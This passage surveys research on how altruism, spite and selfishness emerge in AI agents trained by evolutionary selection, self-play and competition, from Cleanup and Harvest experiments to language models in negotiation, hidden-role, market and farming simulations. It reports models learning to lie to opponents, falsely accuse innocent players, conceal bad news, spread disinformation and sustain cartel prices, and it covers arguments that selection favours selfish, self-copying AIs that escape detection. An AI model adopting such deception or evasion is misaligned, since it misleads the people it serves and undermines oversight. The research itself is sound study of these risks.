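One comparison isolates the effect of the evolved rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues tested pairs of identical agents on a version of the game without opponents, which none of them had trained on. Agents trained by self-play on the game's standard points captured 9 flags per match, those trained in a population on the same points captured 14, and those trained in a population on evolved rewards captured 23. Evolution clearly found rewards that were better to learn from, but that is not the same as finding better attitudes towards other players.

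Such rewards are also hard to interpret as selected preferences because the losing agent copied the winner's weights together with its rewards. A mediocre reward could have spread because it belonged to an agent that already played well. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. To select a preference for its own effects, a training program would have to try the same reward with many different policies.

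### Selecting altruism in Cleanup and Harvest

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, made that separation and ran the closest test of whether selection in a training population produces altruism. They trained 50 agents, which played one of two simple video games in groups of five. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each agent saw only the part of the map around it.

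In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. Each agent does best in the short run by picking quickly, but the group does best if everyone holds back. In both games, an agent can also tag another, which takes 1 point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

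Each agent learned from its own points plus an internal reward, which a very small neural network calculated from the recent points of all five players. (Another version used the points players expected to receive, but it was less stable and generally did worse.) Evolution changed the numbers in this reward network by 0.1 up or down, so a number could change sign and reverse an attitude. The researchers compared two ways of forming groups and three arrangements for the internal reward.

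Random matching could group any five agents together. Assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. It measured cooperation in Cleanup by the time an agent spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far an agent's score fell below the group's average.

In one arrangement, agents had no reward network. In another, each agent had its own, and evolution selected these networks by that agent's points. In the third, the reward networks formed a separate population, and the program drew one for each episode and gave it to all five players. Evolution selected these shared networks by the group's total points, but still selected the players' policies by their individual points.

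| Matching | Reward network | Group's points in Cleanup | Group's points in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 | 400 |
| Random | One per agent | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Assortative | None | No improvement | No improvement |
| Assortative | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the group | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

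Wang and colleagues give only the two baseline scores as numbers and plot the others. In Harvest, a group gets 400 points if everyone picks as fast as possible.

The second row fits the theory for hidden preferences and random matching. An agent that valued the apples its partners collected would have cleaned more and collected less, and its partners had no reason to single it out for better treatment. Wang and colleagues conclude that individual reward networks tended to evolve to be selfish, as evolutionary theory predicted.

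The third row is more surprising, since assortment on its own should favour cooperation. The likely explanation is that selection acted on policies rather than preferences. The program could copy an agent that happened to clean, but reinforcement learning then resumed, and the only reward available was for collecting apples, so each copy would gradually have unlearned its cleaning. Cleaning did bring better partners in the next episode, but the learning rule counted only rewards within the current one. Selection on a reward network had a lasting effect because learning changed the policy but not the reward.

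The result in the last row has much in common with assortment, although nobody had to identify cooperative agents. All five players in a group used the same shared reward network, so it never met a different one. The group's total was therefore five times its players' average score, and ranking networks by either measure gives the same order. Altruism succeeded because players with a selfish reward network could never exploit altruists, which corresponds to σ = 1.

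The successful reward networks differed between the games in a way that a single altruism weight would not capture. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network's two components evolved large weights of opposite sign, which would allow another player's apples to count for or against an agent depending on how many it had taken. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed this complexity to prevent overpicking.

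In a population of 50, tagging is barely above the threshold for spite. The tagger loses 1 point and the average score of the other 49 agents falls by 1.02, so the tagger gains 0.02 points relative to them. In a population of 30, the gain would be 0.72. In Harvest, agents with their own reward networks tagged one another more than agents with a shared one. But agents may also tag to punish greedy picking, so the extra tags don't establish that spite evolved.

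The experiment has other limits. The plotted error ranges cover differences among agents in a population whose members copied one another, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the experiment were rerun from the start. Every reward network received accurate information about all players' points, and assortative matching relied on a record of behaviour that agents outside a laboratory might falsify. Wang and colleagues could inspect the reward that evolution had selected, but they did not test whether the trained policies pursued the same aim in a different game.

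### Preferences that researchers set by hand

In most related experiments, researchers assign social preferences and observe the effects. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. They gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided between itself and the rest of its group, expressed as an angle. A target of 0° meant everything for the agent itself, 45° meant equal shares, and 90° meant everything for the others. Each agent's training reward was its own points minus a penalty for missing its target.

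The table shows the group's average total, then a measure of equality from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same amount).

| Population | Harvest with patches | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588; 0.90 | −10; 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666; 0.97 | 1; 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553; 0.29 | 564; 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168; 0.76 | 1,939; 0.87 |

When all agents were extreme altruists, most worked for the group while a few specialized in collecting apples. The group's total was fairly high, but it went mostly to a few agents. In Cleanup, a mixed population did more than three times as well as the uniform altruists and shared the proceeds far more evenly. Giving every agent the same altruistic reward can therefore produce a worse result than varying the reward.

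Such a mixture might not survive selection. Agents with higher angles cleaned more, and cleaning takes time away from collecting apples. A program that copied agents according to their individual points might well remove the ones that kept the group productive. McKee and colleagues did not select among preferences, but they suggested evolutionary methods for finding the best mixture.

Few later experiments have taken up that suggestion. The nearest is *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025), which gives each agent a string of artificial genes and adds the other player's payoff to its reward, multiplied by the share of genes they have in common. Genetic similarity therefore serves as α. In one experiment, 64 agents with different strings learned a separate response to each opponent in a prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated when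 similarity exceeded the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is Hamilton's rule for when helping relatives can spread. Without the added term, they all defected. The experiment shows how agents behave with a given α, but because the genes stayed fixed, it doesn't show which α would survive. Rosseau and colleagues propose evolving populations as the next step.

Work from 2026 also mostly keeps preferences fixed. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on the ultimatum game with a fairness reward whose weight the researchers choose, and finds that a larger weight produces fairer offers. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) makes every learner self-interested and varies the rule for keeping a partner, for example by letting a pair stay together only if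 both cooperated. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) does include selection among copied AI agents, but the copies face a common environment and don't play against one another.

Population-based training is spreading to language-model agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a way for teams of these agents to discover useful specializations. Nobody has yet used such agents to repeat the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Nobody has directly tested the prediction that relative scoring makes agents spiteful, either. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list among the "largely unanswered" questions whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

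## What do language models learn when trained in games or against rivals?

Before a language model is trained in a game, it has already learned from human text and usually from examples of helpful answers. Game training can therefore remove a cooperative habit as well as create one. Models vary widely in how cooperative they are at the start. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 released models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

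Some of this cooperation depends on wording. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions in a prisoner's dilemma were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but mixed the two actions when the labels were "Circle" and "Square". The labels don't change the payoffs, so a preference over payoffs would not explain the difference.

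Ordinary training that involves no games can also reduce cooperation. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven families of models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Copies of each model played 200 rounds together and could see the previous 40. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, the text predictors cooperated 54 per cent of the time. This fell to 16 per cent after training on demonstrations and 12 per cent after further training on preferences or rewards.

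### Learning to be greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models in three two-player dilemmas, each lasting several rounds so that players could respond to one another. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B to make the game harder to recognize. In the second, Split No-Comm, players divided hats, books and balls that might be worth more to one player than the other. Both players knew the values, and each stated how many of each item it claimed.

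The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then claim coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them:

$$\text{coins for player } i = \frac{10\,c_i}{\max(10,\; c_i + c_j)}$$

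Here c is the number claimed. The pair does best when both tell the truth and all the coins go to the player who values them more, which averages 50 points each per round. If both always claim everything, they average 27.5. But within a single round, a higher claim always brings more coins, so each player is tempted to claim more, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players see the hands and claims after each round, and can punish greed or lies in the next.

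Piche and colleagues first used standard reinforcement learning in self-play, rewarding each side for its own points. Models from several families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially cooperated enough to score above the greedy payoff, but training removed this cooperation. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy payoff before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play.

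The agents in Trust-and-Split reported their hands honestly and then claimed every coin. Lying would probably have gained them little, since a partner that always claims everything ignores what it is told. When the opponent could be misled, the same kind of training produced deception. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 updates, the smaller model began to gain at the larger one's expense. It sometimes said that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed less. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Only one side was learning in these runs, so they show what a learner can gain from a fixed opponent, but not how two opponents would end up behaving if both adapted.

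### Advantage Alignment

Unlike standard reinforcement learning, opponent-shaping methods take into account that the opponent is learning too. An early one, LOLA, calculated how the learner's actions would change the opponent's next update, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights, so it can't be used for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which needs less computation.

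An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Standard training uses only the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment adds a term that contains the opponent's advantage, A²:

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

The sum measures how well recent rounds went for the learner, γ discounts rounds further apart in time, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The update favours actions that help the opponent if recent rounds went well for the learner, and actions that hurt the opponent if they went badly. The method assumes that an opponent chooses an action more often when it expects to earn more from it, so repaying good treatment should lead the opponent to treat the learner well more often.

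Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the learner scored 1 point above average in the only earlier round. The weight on the opponent's advantage is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the same prisoner's dilemma as before, a learner that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and its partner gains 3. Counting only the current round's points, cooperation's value in the update is −2 + 0.81 × 3 = 0.43 higher than defection's. If the learner had instead scored 1 point below average in the earlier round, the weight would be −0.81 and the result −4.43. The extra term therefore acts like an α that is altruistic when recent rounds went better than average and spiteful when they went worse, although the agent's reward is still its own points.

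The Qwen model, trained against a mixture of current and past copies of itself, averaged 2.96 points per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared with 1.0 when Piche and colleagues removed the extra term. The table gives average points per round in the other games, with the first-named player's score first. "Cooperators" are agents rewarded for the pair's total points in Trust-and-Split, and agents that follow a fixed rule in Split No-Comm.

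| Pair | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |
| Two cooperators | 49.9 each | 127.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 and 50.6 | 68.3 and 141.7 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 26.2 and 30.0 | 82.0 and 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 44.9 and 37.1 | 134 and 102.7 |

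Agents trained on the pair's total reward do best with one another but lose badly to greedy agents. Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the joint gain but lose little to a greedy partner. When Piche and colleagues froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner learned to cooperate because it could not earn more any other way.

Pairing the agents with different partners gives evidence about their motives that self-play scores do not. The agents did not keep cooperating with greedy partners, as an unconditional altruist would have, and they took more than an equal share from cooperators. Both results are consistent with a self-interested agent that reciprocates when doing so benefits it, but an agent that valued reciprocity for its own sake might behave in much the same way.

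The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3, all three runs broke down into malformed text. Training, though not use of the finished model, also requires the opponent's rewards, which a company would rarely have for a competitor's agent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more than two players by adding one such term for each opponent.

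### Competing for an audience

In many markets, rivals affect each other only through the choices of customers or voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters, in simulations of three such markets. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

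For each item, one model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred. The model was then trained to reproduce the message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Each model trained once on each of the 1,024 items. The prompts told the models to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked the resulting messages for false or harmful content.

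El and Zou summarize their results as 6.3 per cent more sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, 4.9 per cent more votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and 7.5 per cent more engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests with the untrained model, so "6.3 per cent more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3 per cent of the time. The first two pairs combine figures from different training runs, and the results are less uniform when each gain is matched to the harm from the same run.

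| Market, model and method | Wins against untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, imitation | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen, imitation | 50.1% | 0.91%, 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections, Qwen, imitation | 52.4% | 5.70%, 6.97% | +22.3% |
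| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% | −28.9% |

Harmful content, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, rose after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. But harm and success did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate without winning more customers, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Because El and Zou compare each trained model with the untrained one, some of the increase in harm may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from selecting the winning message.

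No rival was learning in this design. Both messages came from the same model, and one could reduce the other's chances only by being more attractive. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an audience's choices select messages, but it provides little evidence about spite or how competitors adapt to each other. It is also weak evidence of a preference for deceiving people. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. That could reflect a habit of adding concrete detail rather than an intention to mislead.

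Models can also start behaving competitively without any change to their weights. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four leading models that the loser of a debate would be removed from the platform. The models' average score for exaggeration, aggression and similar behaviour rose from 0.25 to 1.15 on one set of questions. But competition does not always reward harm. In a *MemeEconomy* (2026) tournament of ten agents with fixed weights, those that made the fewest harmful choices finished at the top.

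### Does training on games carry over to other tasks?

Developers who train language models on zero-sum games mostly want to improve the models' reasoning. SPIRAL, a self-play system by Liu and colleagues, trained a small Qwen model on three games and raised its average score on eight mathematics and knowledge benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5. Training against a fixed opponent worked less well because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

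*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new zero-sum games. Imitating a larger model's play in these games raised a small Qwen model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Across four models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points, so most of the improvement came from imitation. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure whether a model has become less cooperative or less honest. The training also gave no reason for α to change, since α has no effect on choices in a zero-sum game.

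Games with hidden roles show social side effects more clearly. In Werewolves, for example, two players are secretly wolves, and the four villagers must find them by discussion and voting. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on three such games, first by imitating winners and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it when its team won. In the main version, the model controlled one player, frozen copies of an earlier version of it played its teammates, and a frozen Gemma model played the other side.

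The model's win rate rose from 33 to 81 per cent on these games and from 39 to 54 per cent on three games it had not trained on. With self-play, the model improved just as quickly at first, but its performance collapsed after about 90 updates, when it began producing text until it hit the length limit. In the main version, the win rate kept rising on the training games between 180 and 240 updates but fell from 54 to 45 per cent on the three new games.

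Training changed how the model deceived more than how often. When it played a hidden role, the share of its speeches accusing players it knew to be innocent rose from 22 per cent before reinforcement learning to 34 per cent after 180 updates, while known falsehoods fell from 13 to 8 per cent. Accusations are harder to disprove than false statements about the game's record.

The same shift appeared outside the games, when He et al. tested the model in conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 per cent of conversations, while concealment and evasion rose from 27 to 45 per cent, with no significant change in truthful answers. This is the most direct evidence here that competitive training can affect conduct in a different task. But the model's greater success in hidden roles didn't carry over to a new opponent. After reinforcement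 learning, its win rate in those roles rose from 52 to 74 per cent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 per cent against an unfamiliar Qwen model. The learned deception looks more like a set of techniques that worked on Gemma than a general skill or aim.

Such effects may be weaker on tasks that differ more from the training task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines models that misbehave widely after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The fine-tuning affected a response less when the prompt was further from those examples in the original model's internal representation. Conversations about hiding information resemble hidden-role games more than most of an assistant's work does, so the shift He and colleagues found may be weaker elsewhere.

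Rewarding only wins is also an unreliable way to train models. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models this way against frozen opponents, and in most games results rose and fell without lasting improvement. Rewarding specific skills worked better. One model's accuracy at identifying players' sides in the game Avalon rose from about 55 to 78 per cent.

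### Same reward, different rivals

The rival an agent trains against can entirely determine whether it appears cooperative, passive or vengeful. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a very small Qwen model to set prices in a two-firm market, always rewarding it for its own profit. The rival was a copy that was also learning, a program that matched the model's last price (tit-for-tat), or a program that cheated by undercutting it.

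They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and duplicated the running market. In the duplicate, they forced one firm to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period and compared the other firm's price with its price in the original. The table gives the first training run for each rival. A price of 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist would charge. A response of 1 means the firm matched the cut in full.

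| Rival in training | Price | Share of extra cartel profit earned | Response to a price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning copy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The last two agents earn the same profits for different reasons. The agent that trained against tit-for-tat learned that its rival would respond to a price cut by cutting too, so it kept its own prices high, but it never punishes a rival that cuts. The agent that faced a cheater learned to match cuts, which made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable for the rival in four of nine runs. This agent was trained only on its own profit, even though its retaliation looks like spite.

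### Comparison with the theory of hidden preferences

Opponents in these experiments see each other's moves and sometimes messages, but not each other's training rewards. This is close to the case of hidden preferences, where Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved that a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Greedy play in the three dilemmas fits that prediction, and so do the near-competitive prices that Tran and Yu found in self-play. But a repeated game usually has cooperative equilibria as well, so the theorem also fits the case where a selfish learner faced a frozen Advantage Alignment agent and could do no better than cooperate. The training method determined which of these outcomes appeared.

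Copies of the agent trained against tit-for-tat keep their prices high even though either could gain by undercutting the other, so they are not in equilibrium. Training prepared them for an opponent that punishes undercutting, and they never learned that their new opponent doesn't. Tran and Yu also used self-play to train a model to trade in a simulated market, and it learned to order exactly the value shown in its prompt. This earned as much as a cartel would, although a trader that deviated would have earned more. The model followed the same rule when trading alone, so it wasn't cooperating with anyone. Like the agents in Gamba's model, these agents never gather the experience that would correct them.

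As in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, greedy play in Trust-and-Split is compatible with many preferences. Suppose an agent values each coin at 1 point and its partner claims all ten coins. If the agent also claims all ten, it gets 5 points and its partner gets 50. If it claims none, it gets 0 and its partner gets 100. If α is the weight the agent puts on its partner's points, it prefers to claim all ten whenever 5 + 50α > 100α, or α < 0.1.

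In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested which payoffs make released models change their choice, which helps distinguish such preferences. An agent could earn a reward of 0.35 for itself or accept a cost to discover a danger facing another agent. Malenfant varied the cost and the agent's share of the benefit, and separately checked that the models understood the payoffs. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice at almost exactly the payoffs where a self-interested agent would. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46 per cent of the cases where helping left it worse off, and Fable 5 in 98 per cent, although both calculated the payoffs perfectly.

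This apparent altruism did not hold across versions of the task. When Fable 5 had to play the full game with another agent instead of a scripted partner, it bought the information in 56 per cent of cases when it was free and never when it cost 0.40. A single weight on the other agent's payoff doesn't describe this behaviour well.

Even when researchers choose the utility function, training may not produce an agent that consistently maximizes it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on choices generated from a stated utility function, then estimating the function's parameters from the trained model's choices in economic games. Fine-tuning changed the estimates substantially, but the models' actions sometimes conflicted with their stated beliefs about what others would do.

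## What happens when language-model agents are copied according to their success?

Developers and users can change how a language-model agent behaves without retraining a model, by rewriting the agent's instructions or switching it to another model. If people, or a program, copy the setups that do well and drop the rest, the setups evolve much as preferences do in the economists' models. Some researchers expect this process to fill the world with AIs that disregard people.

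### The argument that selection favours selfish AIs

The best-known version of the argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, since companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and imitate whichever sell best. Hendrycks adds two premises, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies that tightly control their AIs will lose to those that don't.

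One of his examples compares an agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will generally do better.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it helps an agent's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. His claim is about fitness. An agent with any α could be selfish in this sense, so the argument doesn't predict which subjective preferences AIs will have.

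The argument depends on two assumptions, that what helps an AI spread tends to harm people and that competition is strong enough to override people's wish for safe products. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute the second in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They argue that people choose which AIs to keep and can select for docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a response to a paper on evolvable AI by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher.

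Selecting for obedience works only if buyers can recognize it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows that even a small failure to recognize which machines copy themselves too much is enough for self-copying machines to take over the economy, the outcome that Hadfield and Koh summarize. In the efficient economy, every machine makes exactly one copy of itself and spends the rest of its output on goods for people. Copying errors occasionally produce a machine that makes slightly more than one copy. If firms can read each machine's code, the market can price these machines at zero, so their owners have no reason to supply them with enough electricity to multiply.

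Suppose instead that buyers see only a noisy count of the copies, which can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is then detected only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if firms destroyed all its copies whenever they detected it, it would leave 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies on average, so it would spread. Ely and Szentes prove that some small deviation can always spread this way unless the count is perfect.

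The proof depends on the largest errors being very rare, so the distribution of errors can matter more than their maximum size. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same machine would reveal itself 5 per cent of the time, and destroying its copies would be enough to stop it.

AIs might also depend on people to recover from failures. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AIs that share weights and so can all fail at once. After a failure, people restore some of the AIs, preferably those that have been helpful. Helping people uses resources that an AI could have used to copy itself, but it makes the AI more likely to be restored. Because a family's growth compounds over many generations, a large loss in one generation makes later ones smaller, so selection can favour helping people even though it slows copying.

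Suppose that a failure strikes in 2 per cent of generations and that helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources. If people always recognize helpful AIs, and AIs can't recover by themselves, selection favours families that help 20 per cent of the time, which is the chance of failure divided by the share of resources used. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, this rate falls to zero if people's accuracy in recognizing helpful AIs drops below about 86 per cent, or if AIs can restore for themselves about a fifth of what people would restore. Rewards in normal times can make selection favour helping all the time, provided that they at least replace the resources used and go to the AIs that help. Dependence on people is not enough by itself to make selection favour helping, because an AI that never helps can depend on them just as much.

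### The farming game

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, takes human control away altogether and asks whether AI agents could keep one another helpful. He simulates 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, which must trade to make beer. An agent runs each farm according to a constitution, a list of up to ten written principles that is also its only memory. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna makes all the decisions. Each round goes as follows:

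1. Every agent chooses between two kinds of seed. Yields differ from farm to farm, so agents have a reason to note in their constitutions which seeds do well.
2. The program pairs barley farms with hops farms at random. Each agent sees its partner's constitution, or a summary of it, and accepts or refuses the trade. Both must accept for there to be any beer.
3. Every agent decides what percentage of its beer to send to people, and invests the rest in expansion.
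4. Each farm has a 25 per cent chance that the model rewrites one of its principles from scratch, using only the events of the latest round. Every agent then revises its whole constitution.
5. The program removes 40 farms and fills their places with new ones. The more beer a farm invested, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits its constitution.

Fitness is therefore the beer an agent invests, and anything it gives to people lowers it directly.

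Chassang compared three starting constitutions, running each ten times for 100 rounds. Altruists had two principles, to send at least half their beer to people and to avoid rotten seeds. Enforcers had a third, to refuse to trade with anyone who had not committed to sending at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers had a fourth, to trade only with partners who were selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".

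| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Units sent to people | Units produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcers | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcers | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

These figures are totals and averages for whole runs. Each extra rule raised the share people received, but norm enforcers sent hardly more beer than enforcers, because almost a quarter of the norm enforcers' trades failed. By the last 20 rounds, the share had fallen to about 6 per cent in all three groups.

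The constitutions' commitment to people weakened, became conditional or was replaced by notes about seeds and growth, though few constitutions became purely selfish. Agents kept refusing trades for longer than they kept sharing, so by the end they were still giving up trades to enforce sharing when little sharing remained.

### Resisting one invasion but not many

To explain these results, Chassang uses a simpler model in which every trade yields one unit of beer and each agent has a fixed type. Altruists fail at once because, if they send half their beer to people, a selfish newcomer that trades with them invests twice as much as they do.

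Enforcers would refuse to trade with that newcomer, but they would accept one that shares its beer and trades with everybody. Such a newcomer does at least as well as the enforcers, so enforcement can fade away, and selfish agents can then move in. Adding a rule against trading with non-enforcers leaves the same problem, because nobody checks whether agents follow the new rule. The norm enforcers' last principle solves this by applying to itself as well. An agent that drops any part of the constitution, including that principle, loses its trading partners, rather like the newcomers that meet discriminating residents in Herold and Kuzmics's model.

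Let s be the share of beer that norm enforcers send to people, and u the fraction of farms that are selfish. Norm enforcers trade only with one another, which leaves selfish agents to trade among themselves. On average, a norm enforcer then invests (1 − s)(1 − u) and a selfish agent invests u. Norm enforcers do better as long as

$$u < \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

At s = 0.5 the limit is one third, so selfish farms die out when there are only a few of them. The norm enforcers therefore pass the usual test of evolutionary stability.

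That test considers only one small invasion. In a finite population where new types keep appearing, selfish farms will eventually exceed one third of the population by chance, and selection will then spread them through the rest. Norm enforcers starting from a selfish population would have to reach two thirds by chance. Economists compare these chances by working out where a population spends its time in the long run as mutations become ever rarer. An outcome that keeps a positive share of that time is called stochastically stable.

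Chassang works this out for N farms that change hands one at a time, with mutations equally likely in both directions. The chance that a single selfish farm takes over a population of norm enforcers, and the chance of the reverse, are

$$\left(\frac{1}{2-s}\right)^{N-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^{N-1}$$

The ratio of the second chance to the first is (1 − s)^(N−1), and the share of time that norm enforcers hold the population can't exceed this ratio. With s = 0.5 and N = 100, the ratio is 0.5^99, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.

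This bound shows which way the population will eventually shift, but it doesn't explain why sharing collapsed within 100 rounds. The first formula gives a selfish farm a chance of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of taking over, so if mutations were rare, a population of 100 norm enforcers would last longer than any experiment.

Mutations were so common in the simulation that selfish farms could appear without much luck. The random rewrite picks one of ten slots in the constitution, so each round a farm has a 2.5 per cent chance of losing any given principle. Norm enforcers have three principles about sharing and trade, so their chance of losing one of them is 7.5 per cent. If selection did not remove the altered farms, more than a third of all farms would have lost one of these principles by the sixth round. Some of the replacements may have been harmless, but this estimate also leaves out any damage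 from the general revision of every constitution each round.

### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers are weakest when they are few, because they give beer away and refuse most trades they are offered. Chassang's "pragmatic" enforcers avoid this by behaving selfishly while they are a minority. They trade with everyone and share nothing, so they earn exactly what selfish agents earn. Once they pass a threshold of at least half the population, they trade only with one another. They begin to share at a second threshold, when their majority is large enough to make up for the beer they give away. If they eventually share half their beer, the second threshold must be at least two thirds of the population.

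With these thresholds, pragmatic enforcers never do worse than selfish agents, whatever the mix. Chassang proves that in the two-type model they make up the whole population at least half of the time in the long run, however many farms there are. But people get nothing from them while they are scarce. In one of his numerical examples, they start to exclude others when they make up 50 per cent of the population, start sharing at 85 per cent and share in full only at 95 per cent.

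The version for language models is less extreme. Agents are instructed to send people at least half their beer if their trading partner is committed to sharing, and 30 per cent otherwise. They also learn what share of all beer people received in the last round. If that share was above 40 per cent, they apply all the norm enforcers' restrictions. If it was below, they ask only that a partner send people something.

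Pragmatic enforcers sent people 33.0 per cent of their beer, or 4,334 units, about a quarter more than norm enforcers did. With only ten runs each, that difference is at the edge of statistical significance. The pragmatic enforcers' trades succeeded no more often than the norm enforcers' did. Their sharing still declined over time but stayed above that of the other groups throughout.

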